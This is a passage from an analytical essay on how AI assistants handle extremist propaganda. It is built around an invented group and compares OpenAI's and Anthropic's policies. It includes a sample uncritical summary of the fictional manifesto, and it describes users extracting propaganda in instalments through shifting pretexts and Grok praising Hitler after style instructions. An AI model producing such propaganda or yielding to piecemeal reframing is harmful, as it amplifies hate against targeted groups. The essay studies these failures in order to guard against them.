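Results are worse when the meaning depends on who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models, most of them from 2024, on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. The models' agreement with annotators from those groups ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

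Putting definitions in the prompt helped some of these models, including GPT-4o, but made Llama 3 worse. ShieldGemma improved only because it became more lenient towards all the posts, including hateful ones. The inoculation studies had the reverse problem, because people who became more suspicious of everything could appear to have better judgement. So explaining a distinction to a model, as Gligorić and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it.

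An assistant that is good at telling when a user is reporting a claim rather than endorsing it can still be fooled, because people can present promotion as reporting, as Gligorić and colleagues also warn. A League member could put "some people are saying" in front of every line of the manifesto, and it would still work as propaganda.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

The assistant can avoid much of this guesswork by checking whether its own answer would work as propaganda if someone copied it out of the conversation, as the journalist's five unattributed sentences would.

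The main argument for this test is that users gain nothing by lying about their purpose, because a promoter gets the same attributed summary as a journalist, and it is useful only to the journalist. Honest users also don't have to explain themselves.

But some legitimate work fails the test. A court may need an exact translation of all six pages, and anyone who copies it will have a working manifesto in a new language. If the assistant judged only the output, it would have to refuse the court or ruin the translation with interruptions.

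Some harmful help also passes the test of whether the text would persuade anyone if posted. If the assistant explains that page three is weak because it has no figures, the League could make some up. If it explains which sentence breaks a moderation rule, a League member would know what to reword. Both explanations could improve the next edition.

The test also leaves out what users say about their plans. Suppose someone asks for a summary to hand out at the League's stall on Saturday. The same summary might be harmless for most users, but the assistant now knows what this one is for. OpenAI has its models refuse in cases like this, even where they would give the same information to someone else.

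A hostile user can also cut as much from an answer as they like. Anyone can delete "the League claims" from a sentence, and an answer written to stay safe after any amount of editing could hardly describe the manifesto at all. A sensible test assumes that people copy a whole paragraph without rewriting it, which is how careless sharing usually works. It need not cover people willing to edit more than that, because they could write the leaflet themselves almost as easily.

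Even with these exceptions, the copying test is a better starting point than a guess about the user. The explanation comes out ahead in the table mainly because it does so little harm when a promoter uses it, so the number of promoters matters much less. The guess still matters for texts that can't pass the test, such as the full translation, and for users who have said what they intend to do.

### Asking users why they want it

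An assistant can also deal with the uncertainty by asking users about their intent. Two leading developers take different views of this in documents about a year old. OpenAI's specification forbids its models to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The ban appears among its rules on illicit behaviour, where the example is a question about the volume of a spherical bomb. If the intent is unclear and no other rule prevents it, the model should normally assume the best and answer.

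Anthropic, by contrast, counted it as a strength that Claude Opus 4.5 asked probing questions more consistently than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, before giving potentially sensitive information. In one test, a user wanted a strategy for targeting elderly people on social media. Opus 4.5 asked what the content was, whereas Opus 4.1 helped without asking. In another, a user wanted better prompts for an image generator. Opus 4.5 pointed out that the images would closely resemble propaganda for violent movements and asked for context, while Opus 4.1 wrote a first set of prompts before it recognised the problem.

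The argument against asking users their purpose is that promoters can lie and honest users may leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 10,000 users are promoters, that all 50 answer "research", and that 5% of the others give up rather than explain themselves. Asking then stops no promoters and leaves about 500 honest users without an answer. A parent may not want to tell a company what was on their child's laptop. Someone partly persuaded by the propaganda may take the question as an accusation and return to extremists who don't ask for a reason.

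Asking users what they want the text for can still identify some promoters, because not all of them lie, and a follow-up question can expose those who lie badly. Asking was clearly better than what Opus 4.1 did with the image prompts. Questions can also improve the answer for honest users, because a journalist deciding which lines to print needs something different from a researcher tracing an argument.

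The two policies conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI bans questions that users must answer before they get help, but it still lets the model ask what a user needs. Anthropic was describing how a model behaved in tests, not setting a rule. The policies do disagree about requests where the user's reply would decide whether they get any help, and for most work on propaganda OpenAI has the better argument. An attributed summary is safe enough to give to anyone without asking, while a recruitment leaflet is too dangerous to provide on the basis of a reply the model can't verify. Only a few requests fall in between, such as the full translation, and for those the deploying business's system prompt is usually better evidence than a sentence from the user.

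A practical rule is to ask only when the assistant could safely act on a false reply. If the teacher wants a class exercise, this question passes:

> How old are your pupils, and which technique should they learn to spot?

A League member who falsely claims to teach sixteen-year-olds will get a worksheet about scapegoating. Asking "Are you really a teacher?" doesn't work, because the member could lie and get the leaflet.

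### When study drifts into production

A conversation can move from studying propaganda to producing it without any single message that looks alarming. The user might begin by asking how the League's argument works and, many turns later, have a nearly finished leaflet. Each request differs little from the one before, so an assistant that compares it only with the previous turn will see no reason to stop.

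The copying test helps here if the assistant applies it to everything it has written, including pieces in separate messages. If it wouldn't have written the whole text for one request, it shouldn't write it in instalments. The assistant also has to remember how the conversation began. Anthropic tested this in automated conversations of up to 15 turns, some of them about violent extremism, and found that Opus 4.5 was better than its predecessor at tracking changes in a user's intent. Opus 4.5 replied, "I notice this is the fifth reframing in our conversation", when one user kept giving new reasons for wanting technical details about weapons.

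A change in what the user asks for doesn't by itself prove bad faith. A teacher will naturally move from analysing the manifesto to planning a lesson on it. Rewording a request after a refusal isn't suspicious either. In the example above, the filter refused 2,030 people, and all but 40 of them were innocent. It is more suspicious if the user's stated purpose keeps changing while the text they want stays the same, because a novelist, a teacher and a moderator wouldn't usually need the same text.

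Even then, the assistant doesn't have to accuse anyone. It can point out what the next change would do and offer something else:

> We started by analysing how the League's argument works, but taking out these labels would turn the notes into a leaflet, so I'd rather keep them. I could add a column showing what each claim leaves out, if that would help with the lesson.

The teacher can use that straight away. A promoter gets a leaflet with its faults marked in the margin.

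## Composing the answer: summary, quotation, translation and critique

The copying test rules out some answers but gives no guidance on what to write instead. Most answers about propaganda will include some kind of summary, but ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that the models tested did worse on document summaries than on any other task.

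### Three summaries of the manifesto

This summary is uncritical:

> Rents have risen beyond what local people can pay, and the waiting list keeps growing. The Velish have taken the homes that local families need. People here have put up with this for too long. One man has already taken a stand, and the law should now bar the Velish from renting or owning a home. Anyone who agrees can join the League and pass its message on.

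This one is so hedged that it is useless:

> This document contains harmful content about a minority group, makes unverified claims about housing, and expresses extreme views that many people would find offensive. Readers should treat it with caution and consult reputable sources.

And this one is good:

> The Orrin League uses a real housing shortage to argue that the Velish, a small minority, should lose the right to a home. The League starts with figures on rents and waiting lists, most of which are correct but none of which are about the Velish (pp. 1–2). It then blames the Velish for the shortage without giving any figures (p. 3). Official statistics show that the Velish rent one home in fifty, and the region has built too few homes. Next, the League scolds readers for putting up with the situation, so that joining looks like courage (p. 4). It praises a man who set fire to a Velish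 hostel and demands a law to bar the Velish from renting or owning a home (p. 5). It ends by asking readers to join the League and spread the manifesto (p. 6). A slogan accusing the Velish of theft heads every page.

The uncritical summary opens with a true sentence in the assistant's own voice and stays in that voice when it reaches the Velish, so the reader can't tell where the facts stop. The hedged summary opens with a warning that names neither the League nor the Velish. The good summary opens with what the League wants. Inoculation research gives some reason to put the warning first, and a reader who knows that the rent figures lead up to a ban will probably read them more carefully.

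The hedged summary also wrongly calls those figures unverified. Anyone can check them, and most are correct. The good summary confirms them but adds, in the same sentence, that none are about the Velish. Without that clause, a League member could quote the sentence as an endorsement.

The uncritical summary states the false claim on page three as fact, and the hedged one reduces it to "claims about housing". The good summary reports the claim, points out the missing figures and corrects it straight away, because a correction at the end of the answer would be easier to crop out. Without the words "in fact", a reader might think the League had supplied the figure of one in fifty. In a real answer, the assistant should also link to the statistics, and if it can't find any, it should say only that the League gives no evidence.

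A good summary of page four describes how the propagandist scolds the reader and explains the purpose of the scolding, whereas an uncritical summary repeats it.

The most serious difference concerns page five, where the League expresses admiration for a man who set fire to a building where people lived. A parent wouldn't learn this from either summary. "Taken a stand" and "extreme views" both leave out the arson, even though whoever wrote the second phrase meant to condemn the League.

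The uncritical summary ends by passing on the League's invitation, whereas the good one reports, without contact details, that the League is recruiting. It also describes the slogan instead of repeating it. A reader who wants to recognise the slogan on a wall will need the exact words, but can ask for them.

### The same facts for four readers

The good summary is more than twice as long as the uncritical one, and many users won't need all of it. A historian comparing movements mostly needs the order of the argument:

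> The League supports its grievance with evidence (pp. 1–2) but offers none for the blame it assigns (p. 3). It then reproaches its readers (p. 4), holds up an arsonist as a model and demands that the Velish lose their housing rights (p. 5), and tries to recruit readers (p. 6). Readers meet the arsonist just after the League has scolded them for doing nothing. The League never mentions that the Velish rent only one home in fifty.

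A reporter on deadline needs the news first, along with a warning about what to check:

> In its manifesto, the Orrin League praises the man who set fire to a Velish hostel and demands a law to bar the Velish from renting or owning homes (p. 5). It blames the Velish for the housing shortage but gives no evidence (p. 3). According to official statistics, they rent one home in fifty. If you need to quote the League, one sentence from page 5 is enough to show that it praises the arsonist. A few of the rent figures on pages 1 and 2 are wrong, so I suggest checking them before you print any.

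For a class of fifteen-year-olds, the sentences should be simpler, and the pupils should have something to work out:

> The Orrin League blames a housing shortage on a minority called the Velish. It starts with accurate statements about rents, but gives no numbers to support blaming the Velish, who rent only one home in fifty. The League wants to deny them homes, and it praises a man who set fire to a hostel where Velish people lived. You could ask the class which claim lacks evidence and why a reader might not notice.

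A curious reader may need only two sentences:

> The Orrin League blames a real housing shortage on the Velish, a small minority who rent only one home in fifty. It wants a law to stop them renting or owning homes, and it praises a man who set fire to a hostel where some of them lived.

All four versions include the demand, the arson and the correction, and all four pass the copying test.

The classroom version follows the approach of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. In a teacher's guide to the museum's exhibition on Nazi propaganda, students define propaganda and say where they see it in their own lives before the teacher gives them the museum's definition. In another of the museum's lessons, they work out how and why Nazi propaganda worked. With a separate museum tool, students take an assertion from a source and look for evidence to support it. An assistant could build a worksheet on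 the manifesto in the same order. Pupils would start with their own definitions, then take the claim on page three and look for figures to support it.

The museum's pupils know how the story ended, but a class reading the League's manifesto would not. Some pupils in that class may be Velish, and others may have parents on the waiting list. A short paraphrase is therefore a safer starting point than page three. People disagree about whether such texts belong in schools at all. According to JTA's *German scholars make their best-selling annotated version of Hitler’s ‘Mein Kampf’*, Germany's Central Council of Jews thought that an annotated edition would "demystify" Hitler's book. Charlotte Knobloch, a Holocaust survivor who had once led the Council, said the book had no place in the classroom.

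### When the exact words matter

Some questions are about the wording itself. A moderator has to point to the sentence that breaks the rule. A reporter who writes that the League praised an arsonist needs proof, because the League may deny it. A historian tracing a phrase through older pamphlets needs the exact phrase. In these cases a paraphrase is weaker evidence and may be unfair to the League.

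An assistant should quote only as much as the point requires. One sentence from page five is enough to prove the praise, and quoting the rest of the paragraph would only give the League more space. It should also quote only from a text it has in front of it, because language models can produce convincing quotations that nobody wrote.

Two sample answers in the *Model Spec* show that quoted propaganda needs more than quotation marks and a date. A user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of the harm. Both answers quote the same three-word line about Jews. The answer that OpenAI approves calls it extremist propaganda, traces it to a 1930s leaflet and explains how it dehumanises people. The rejected answer says only that the line was a common slogan at the time.

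Even in the approved answer, the label and the quotation are in separate sentences, and a screenshot could lose one of them. It is safer to put the quotation and its correction in a single sentence:

> The League repeats on every page that "the Velish took your home", although they rent only one in fifty.

### The annotated "Mein Kampf"

Sometimes a reader needs the whole text. The best-known attempt to publish one responsibly is the German edition of "Mein Kampf" that the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich brought out in January 2016. The state of Bavaria had used its copyright to block German reprints until the copyright expired at the end of 2015.

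Christian Hartmann, who led the project, called it an edition with a standpoint. His team thought publication made sense only if they explained and checked the text sentence by sentence. They wrote more than 3,700 notes of ten kinds. Some correct factual errors or one-sided accounts, some trace Hitler's sources or explain ideological terms, and others compare what he wrote with what his government later did. Hartmann thought the book's crude hatred was less dangerous than its simple division of the world into good and evil, its vague promises, and its mixture of facts, half-truths and lies.

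Wirsching (2017), the institute's director, writes in *Hitler, Mein Kampf* that Hitler had enough from an orphan's benefit and inheritances to live in Vienna without regular work. Hitler himself describes those years as a time of hunger, when he had to earn his bread as a labourer and painter. Wirsching uses the example to explain why readers need the notes, since even a sceptical reader could not discover the truth from the book alone. To deal with cropping in the printed edition, the editors placed their notes around Hitler's text, so that nobody could read a page without noticing the commentary.

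The edition sold 85,000 copies in its first year, according to DW's *Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' becomes best-seller in Germany* (2017). The institute concluded from bookshop data that the buyers were mostly teachers and people interested in politics and history, not right-wing radicals. In a statement quoted by DW, Wirsching said that fears of the book promoting Hitler's ideology had proved "totally unfounded". The data can't support so strong a claim, because they show who bought the book, not how it affected them. Committed neo-Nazis could also download the text without notes. The institute later put its own version online for free, so that people searching for the book would find an annotated copy.

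Some critics objected to the whole idea. Jeremy Adler, a literary scholar whose father survived Auschwitz, wrote an article just before publication, without having seen the edition. In *Absolute Evil*, Adler (2017) argues that reprinting such a text can only spread its author's views and that no editor can control how readers respond. A year later he had read the notes and found many slurs against Jews with no correction beside them. In *Absolute Evil Cannot be Neutralized*, Adler (2017) writes that because the editors promise to correct lies, they appear to agree with any slur they leave without a note.

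Schieder (2017) pointed out in *Hitler's Mein Kampf* that the editors kept Hitler's original page design, so a sympathiser can enjoy the text and ignore everything around it. By his rough count, at least ten of the facing pages meant for notes are empty. He also thought the editors tried to serve both specialists and the public, and fully satisfied neither.

Götz Aly, a historian of Nazi Germany, thought hundreds of the editors' notes to *Mein Kampf* were pointless. When Hitler writes that very few Jews lived in Linz, the editors add that there were no more than 587, which only confirms what he wrote. Aly (2017) also complains that the editors say almost nothing about why Hitler appealed to so many Germans, for example by promising poorer people a chance to rise.

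An assistant has some advantages over these editors. It can write one version for the historian and another for the class, so it doesn't face Schieder's problem of two audiences. In a summary, it can put the correction in the same sentence as the claim. But if it reproduces all six pages with notes, a user can delete the notes in seconds, which is much harder to do with a printed book.

### Translation

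A good translation preserves the text's faults. In the only earlier French translation of "Mein Kampf", from 1934, the translators tidied up Hitler's repetitive, clumsy prose because the custom was to write good French, according to DW's *New French version of Hitler's Mein Kampf hits bookstores*. For the critical edition of 2021, the historian Florent Brayard and his colleagues went through Olivier Mannoni's first draft with him line by line to make it less literary. In CNRS Le Journal's *Mein Kampf reste une source irremplaçable pour la compréhension du nazisme*, Brayard says the French text must not improve on the German in any way.

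Language models write fluently by default, so an assistant could easily repeat the mistake of 1934. If the League rambles for half a page or contradicts itself, the translation should too. The assistant shouldn't soften anything either. If it turns praise for an arsonist into vague approval, a court may conclude that the League broke no law.

Coded terms are harder to translate. Suppose the League calls the Velish "the guests". A literal translation sounds friendly, while a hostile word would add something that the League was careful not to write. The assistant should keep the literal term and explain it the first time it appears:

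> "The guests" is the League's term for the Velish. It implies that they have no right to stay.

In a translation for a court, such notes belong at the end, so nobody mistakes them for part of the document. Each page could have a line at the top identifying it as a translation of the League's manifesto, in case someone shares that page alone.

Other users may not need a full translation. A reporter who can't read the original could start with an English summary and a translation of the one sentence worth quoting.

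### Sorting posts in bulk

A moderator with 4,000 posts to sort needs very little prose. If the assistant adds a sentence about the dangers of extremism to every post, the moderator has to scroll past 4,000 of them, and software that expects a label may fail to read the reply. What the moderator needs is the same label for the same kind of post, from the first to the last. The assistant and the moderator should therefore agree on definitions at the start:

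| Post | Label |
|---|---|
| The man who burned the hostel is a hero. | Praises violence |
| The League calls the man who burned the hostel a hero. | Reports praise |
| Calling him a hero insults everyone who was asleep in there. | Condemns praise |
| Hero. | Unclear without the thread |

Without the "unclear" label, the assistant would have to guess, and might guess differently on similar posts. It can explain doubtful cases, such as a joke about the fire that may or may not count as praise, in one note at the end. After the last post, it could label a few of the early ones again to check for consistency. If the labels have changed, it should tell the moderator before anyone deletes anything.

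### The strongest version, and invented examples

Some users reasonably want the strongest version of an extremist argument, perhaps because they are preparing for a debate or suspect that critics have refuted only a weak one. Aly complained that the "Mein Kampf" edition showed Hitler to be a liar without explaining what his followers had seen in him. Similarly, an assistant can't explain why anyone joins the League if it treats page three as obviously stupid.

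The assistant can set out the argument step by step and say which steps hold:

> The League's best argument starts from a real shortage of homes, and it's fair to ask who should get one first. Many would say the people who have waited longest. But that rule would treat a Velish family like any other, so it gives no reason to ban anyone. To justify a ban, the League would have to show that the Velish cause the shortage, but they rent one home in fifty.

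The improved argument supports an ordinary housing policy, which the assistant could defend at length for anyone who asked, but it doesn't support the ban. Other cases will be harder, because there may be a cleverer argument for the ban than the League's. The assistant can then report that argument briefly, along with the best reply, but it shouldn't invent supporting evidence or turn the argument into a speech. The debater gets less than they asked for, because writing a more persuasive case for taking away people's homes is amplification, even in an academic tone.

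Requests for invented training examples raise a similar problem. A company building a moderation tool might ask for 500 realistic League posts for entirely honest reasons. Under OpenAI's specification, its models may classify or translate what a user supplies, but should not write new forbidden material, even for research or another good cause. Using an imaginary minority offers less protection than it seems to, because anyone can replace "Velish" with the name of a real group.

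The assistant can still label posts that the company has already collected and write fragments as short as those in the table, which wouldn't persuade anyone. It can also write any number of posts that report on or condemn the League, which the company needs because classifiers often mistake such posts for propaganda. But a tool trained only on weak fragments may miss fluent propaganda, so the company will also need real examples, stored where few people can reach them.

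Analysis becomes new propaganda when it starts to persuade the reader. An assistant can write "The League scolds its readers" as analysis, but if its own paragraph scolds the reader, it has written propaganda, whatever the heading. OpenAI rejects a sample answer in which the model disowns Islamic State's views and then writes a recruitment pamphlet for the group. It approves one in which the model explains how such pamphlets work and offers ideas for counter-messages.

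Editing can also cross this line. OpenAI lets its models improve the grammar of sensitive text that a user provides. This is harmless for most such text, but correcting the manifesto's grammar would make it more effective as propaganda.

### Links and web search

When an assistant relies on the League for a claim, it should name the League as the source, because readers can't judge the claim without knowing where it comes from. Whether to link is a separate decision, since a link takes the reader to the League's recruiters. For most readers, a citation such as "The League's manifesto, page 3" is enough. If a historian needs the original, the assistant can link to an archive or an annotated copy. For facts about the League, such as what happened at the hostel, the assistant should cite news reports or scholarship.

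Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's xAI launched in October 2025, shows what happens without such a rule. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that it cited Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, 42 times. Public Citizen's *xAI and Grok’s Antisemitic, White Nationalist Rhetoric Should Immediately Disqualify Them* also reports 107 citations of VDare, another white nationalist site. Futurism's *Grok Shocker* reports that six of the Stormfront links are in the article on "American History X", a film about a neo-Nazi, where they document forum users' opinions of the film. Futurism also found euphemisms such as "advancement of peoples of European descent" in place of "white nationalist". Wikipedia doesn't accept these sites even as evidence of their own views, and relies on what other people have written about them.

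Indicator reports that 2.6 million of Grokipedia's citations, or 6.0%, go to sources that Wikipedia's editors distrust, which implies a total of about 43 million. Only about one in a million leads to Stormfront, but some of these links are where a curious reader might click, including seven in the article on National Vanguard, a now-disbanded neo-Nazi group.

Other assistants may pass such material on. *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (OECD, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini had begun to cite Grokipedia by January 2026. A user would see a link to an encyclopaedia without knowing that its sources might include a neo-Nazi forum. However, the OECD entry is about misinformation in general and doesn't describe a case in which this happened.

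Search tools can also link to the wrong copy of a page. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that such tools made up links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Linking to a copy of a news article mostly deprives the publisher of credit, but a copy of a manifesto may be on a supporter's website, next to a membership form. An assistant should therefore check who runs a page and whether the text is accurate before linking to it.

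### Whether to criticise without being asked

A good summary of extremist propaganda corrects its false claims, even when the user asked only for a summary. Some people would consider this the least an assistant should do, while others would find it preachy. Historians have had much the same argument about whether to correct Hitler's claims when presenting them.

The argument for commentary is that a text or summary without it spreads the message. Wirsching thought it naive to expect politically aware readers to see through "Mein Kampf" unaided, since they lack the facts they need. In 1951 his institute published Hitler's table talk without commentary. Hannah Arendt complained in a review that this let Hitler speak "freely and without contradiction", as he had when he was alive.

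The objection to constant correction is that it treats readers as fools and can make the account less accurate. In *An Unnecessary Undertaking*, the journalist Bahners (2017) objects to the idea of a commentary that contradicts Hitler at every turn, even where any reader can see that he is voicing an ideology. Aly wanted a shorter edition that would invite questions and reflection instead of "automatic resistance". The hedged summary was less accurate because the assistant, in a hurry to disapprove, called correct figures unverified.

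Adler's objection to the missing notes makes the problem harder. Once an assistant has corrected one claim, readers may assume that it accepts all the others, which seems to commit it to correcting everything. But it can avoid this by stating the limits of its checking:

> I've corrected the claim about what caused the shortage. I haven't checked every rent figure.

Moral labels help the reader less than corrections do. In *Response to Jeremy Adler*, the historian Steinweis (2017) argues that calling Nazism "absolute evil" explains nothing about it and draws attention away from the evidence. Calling the manifesto "hateful" in a summary has the same weakness, so the assistant can instead state what the League demands.

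In *‘Mein Kampf’*, Gregor (2017) traces most of the complaints about the edition to one tension between showing how the text works and suppressing its message. A summary eases that tension because the assistant can explain page four without reproducing it. Every summary should attribute claims to their source, so that it reports accurately who said what. By default, the assistant should also correct the false claim on which the whole argument depends, once and with a reason. It can leave out general condemnation unless the user asks for its opinion or seems drawn to the League.

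Users should be able to turn the corrections off. A researcher coding forty manifestos may want only what each one claims, and an assistant's rebuttals would get mixed up with the data. The assistant can then write:

> The League claims that the Velish caused the housing shortage (p. 3). It gives no figures.

Both sentences describe the document without adopting its claim. A supporter who copied them would be telling people that the League has no figures.

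## What developers' rules and the law permit

Developers' rules and the law can each stop an assistant from giving an answer that would pass the copying test. Most developers cover extremism in a line or two. OpenAI covers it at greater length and includes sample answers, so its rules are the easiest to try out on the Orrin League.

### OpenAI's rule on violent extremism

In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". This rule has root authority, the highest of five levels, so neither the user nor the business deploying the model can override it.

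The model would praise or endorse the arson only by speaking well of it in its own voice. Aid covers more, since even a neutral translation could aid the League, as could advice on which sentence of page five breaks a platform's rules. OpenAI doesn't specify how much help counts as aid.

The rule applies only to agendas that promote violence. The League's agenda does, because page five of its manifesto praises a man who set fire to a hostel. If its leaders cut that passage but kept the demand to bar the Velish from renting or owning homes, the manifesto would still be extremist propaganda as defined in the first section, but this rule might no longer cover it. A neighbouring rule against hateful content probably would. In one of that rule's examples, a user asks for all the reasons to put Christians into camps, and the model declines but offers to discuss how religious groups have faced persecution.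 In another, which is closer to the League's demand, a user wants an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn that excludes white people, and the model writes it without the exclusion.

OpenAI allows critical, discouraging or factual discussion of violent extremism in contexts such as news reporting, historical analysis and education. Users don't have to prove that they are historians. In OpenAI's first example, the user writes only "Tell me about ISIS", and the approved answer describes the group's origins, ideology and killings. Whether the context qualifies therefore depends more on how the model answers than on who is asking, which suits an assistant that can't check who its users are.

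The two examples in the previous section show where this allowance stops. The approved answer explains that ISIS recruitment pamphlets divide people into "us" and "them", promise belonging and push for quick action, but it does not provide a pamphlet. The teacher who wants a League leaflet would get a similar answer.

The example about calling an ethnic group "parasites" is less clear. The rejected answer dates the slogan to the 1930s and doesn't praise it. OpenAI rejects it for lacking context and critical framing, which seems a stricter standard than allowing factual discussion. That standard may be meant for propaganda the model supplies, since this user had no text and asked for one. If so, the researcher who pastes in forty manifestos and wants each claim reported without a rebuttal is in a better position than this user.

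The rule also covers users who seem vulnerable to radicalisation. The model should calm the situation and discourage them from getting involved, without lecturing. In the rule's example, a user is thinking of joining ISIS because "They say they defend traditions." The approved answer lists who has designated ISIS a terrorist organisation, mentions its violence and the legal risks, and suggests talking to someone. The answer doesn't discuss tradition, the only reason the user gave.

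This example is rather like the notice in the experiment by Rabb and colleagues, which worked much less well than a conversation about the person's own reasons. But joining an armed group is different from believing a theory, and the legal warning may well deter some people. Still, an assistant that followed the example closely would do worse than one that asked what the user hoped to defend.

Another root rule could hinder counter-speech. OpenAI doesn't let its models write content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. For example, they must not write posts that play on the economic anxieties of young adults in Britain. A youth worker might ask for a message to steer teenage boys on the housing waiting list away from the League. The aim is different, but the request looks similar, so a cautious model might offer only a message for the general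 public. Even when a user asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate, it should give general arguments without tailoring them to him, because he could be posing as the person he wants to manipulate.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the specification, in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The summaries don't mention extremism or requests to transform text, though both updates include small edits that the company doesn't describe. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including one against joining in violent role-play, so the model may refuse to play a violent League recruiter for a teenager. The August update clarifies how to handle false premises, such as the one in "How did the Velish take our homes?"

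### The exception for text the user supplies

OpenAI has a separate root rule for requests to transform content the user supplies, such as a manifesto that a moderator or court translator already has. OpenAI divides forbidden content into three classes. Its models must never produce prohibited content, which covers only sexual content involving minors. Restricted content includes dangerous instructions and private information about people. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is acceptable in suitable contexts. If a user pastes in restricted or sensitive content, the model should carry out limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify or reformat it.

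OpenAI's main reason is that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk. It also notes that many other tools can do this, and that moderators and data labellers have legitimate uses for it.

The first reason is weak when the user can't read the original. The second is stronger, since free translation programs will turn all six pages into English. But OpenAI lists only encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation as examples of what other tools can do. It doesn't mention summarising or paraphrasing, which are the most likely ways to turn a rambling manifesto into a leaflet. For those tasks, the main argument for the exception is that they have legitimate uses.

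The exception applies only to text the user includes in the message, so a link to the manifesto isn't enough. The model can't fill in missing passages, even for a historian whose copy has a torn page. The exception also covers only information, not actions. It lets a model translate an appeal in the manifesto, but not post the translation online.

The exception's most important limit is that it overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content. OpenAI doesn't say outright whether extremist propaganda is either. The extremism rule comes straight after the one on erotica and gore and allows the material in similar contexts, so propaganda is most naturally read as sensitive content. On that reading, the model should translate the whole manifesto.

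On the other reading, the exception does not apply to the ban on aiding violent extremism, and a fluent translation could well count as aid. The ban and the exception are both root rules, and OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. A model would then not translate the manifesto, even for a court that needed it as evidence.

The first reading fits OpenAI's reasons better, because moderators need translations of this kind of text. Even so, OpenAI should name extremist propaganda in the exception. Otherwise, careful readers could disagree about an ordinary request, and two versions of a model could respond to it differently.

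### Whether the examples are too easy

OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that for its examples it usually picks a hard prompt near an important boundary, keeps the number of examples small, and leaves less common cases to separate tests. This contrasts with the criticism that specification examples are too easy to show where the line lies. For instance, few people need help to see that an assistant may describe ISIS but shouldn't recruit for it.

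Some of the examples do fit that description. In the two examples about the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should do the calculation if the user only mentions the bomb, but not if the user wants to build it. The formula is the same in both, so a reader can see that the user's stated plan makes the difference.

None of the extremism examples isolates a single difference so well. The rejected answer about "parasites" lacks criticism, but it also ignores half the request, which was to explain why such language is harmful. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted a neutral, attributed quotation if the user had asked only for that. A better pair would show the same summary of a pasted manifesto with and without "the League claims". OpenAI could also include a request for the strongest version of the League's argument.

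Easy examples are still useful because a model that has learned to avoid the subject may need examples showing that "Tell me about ISIS" deserves an answer. *SpecEval* (2025) and Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) have begun to test whether models follow the rules in practice.

### Anthropic's policy and constitution

Anthropic has a usage policy for its customers and a constitution for its Claude models. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic forbids customers to promote violent extremism or give material support to people or organisations associated with it. They also may not "create, disseminate, or amplify conspiratorial narratives" meant to target a group. That ban could cover page three of the manifesto even if the League had never mentioned the arson.

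In June 2024, Anthropic still forbade customers to "depict support" for extremist organisations. A novelist who wrote a League member as a character could have broken that rule. The current wording is better because a breach now requires material support, which describing a supporter doesn't provide.

The main ban in the section on extremism covers inciting, facilitating and promoting it. A historian who explains the manifesto does none of these in any ordinary sense. The section has no exemption for research, teaching or journalism, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that Anthropic left this out on purpose, because other sections do have exemptions, such as one for authorised security research. "Facilitate" is the vaguest word in the ban, and an express exemption would reassure people whose work involves translating or storing such texts.

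Under the section on surveillance and censorship, customers may not use Claude to identify content to censor on behalf of a government organisation. Oddly, this means a platform's moderator may use it to sort League posts, but a government official who wants the same posts taken down may not, unless the government has negotiated different terms with Anthropic. The rule protects dissidents from a government that calls its critics extremists, but it also hinders officials enforcing a reasonable law.

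The constitution has more influence on how Claude answers. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic generally prefers giving reasons to listing rules, because a model that understands the reasons should cope better with new situations. Anthropic accepts that rules can make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and keeps some "hard constraints" for the most dangerous cases.

The hard constraints in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) cover things like helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but not extremist propaganda, so Claude has to weigh the possible harm of an answer against its benefits. Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, much as in the expected-value table. It also notes that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't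 imply endorsing it. The same is true of explaining why a League member finds page four stirring.

The two companies' approaches would usually produce similar answers about the League, but they are more likely to differ on a request nobody foresaw. Suppose the teacher wants a League leaflet so feeble that the class will laugh at it. A model that applied OpenAI's rule strictly would refuse, because the leaflet is still recruitment material. If a model instead considered why such leaflets are dangerous, it might correctly treat this one as harmless, but it might also get the joke wrong and write something persuasive.

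OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle disagreements about values, and that people can't debate a boundary if the company leaves it to the model. This is a good argument for publishing a rule on propaganda, and Anthropic could publish one without giving up its preference for judgement. Publishing the reason for a rule would also help OpenAI's models handle the feeble leaflet.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids facilitating violent extremism or terrorism. Unlike Anthropic's section on extremism, it mentions possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, though Google decides when to make them. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid users to promote terrorism, but Meta can do little to enforce this once someone has downloaded a model.

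xAI's experience shows that instructions about style can matter as much as rules about extremism. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. The company apologised and blamed instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Mirroring a user's tone may be harmless when the subject is football, but in a thread full of League supporters it would make the assistant sound like one of them.

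### How the law separates study from promotion

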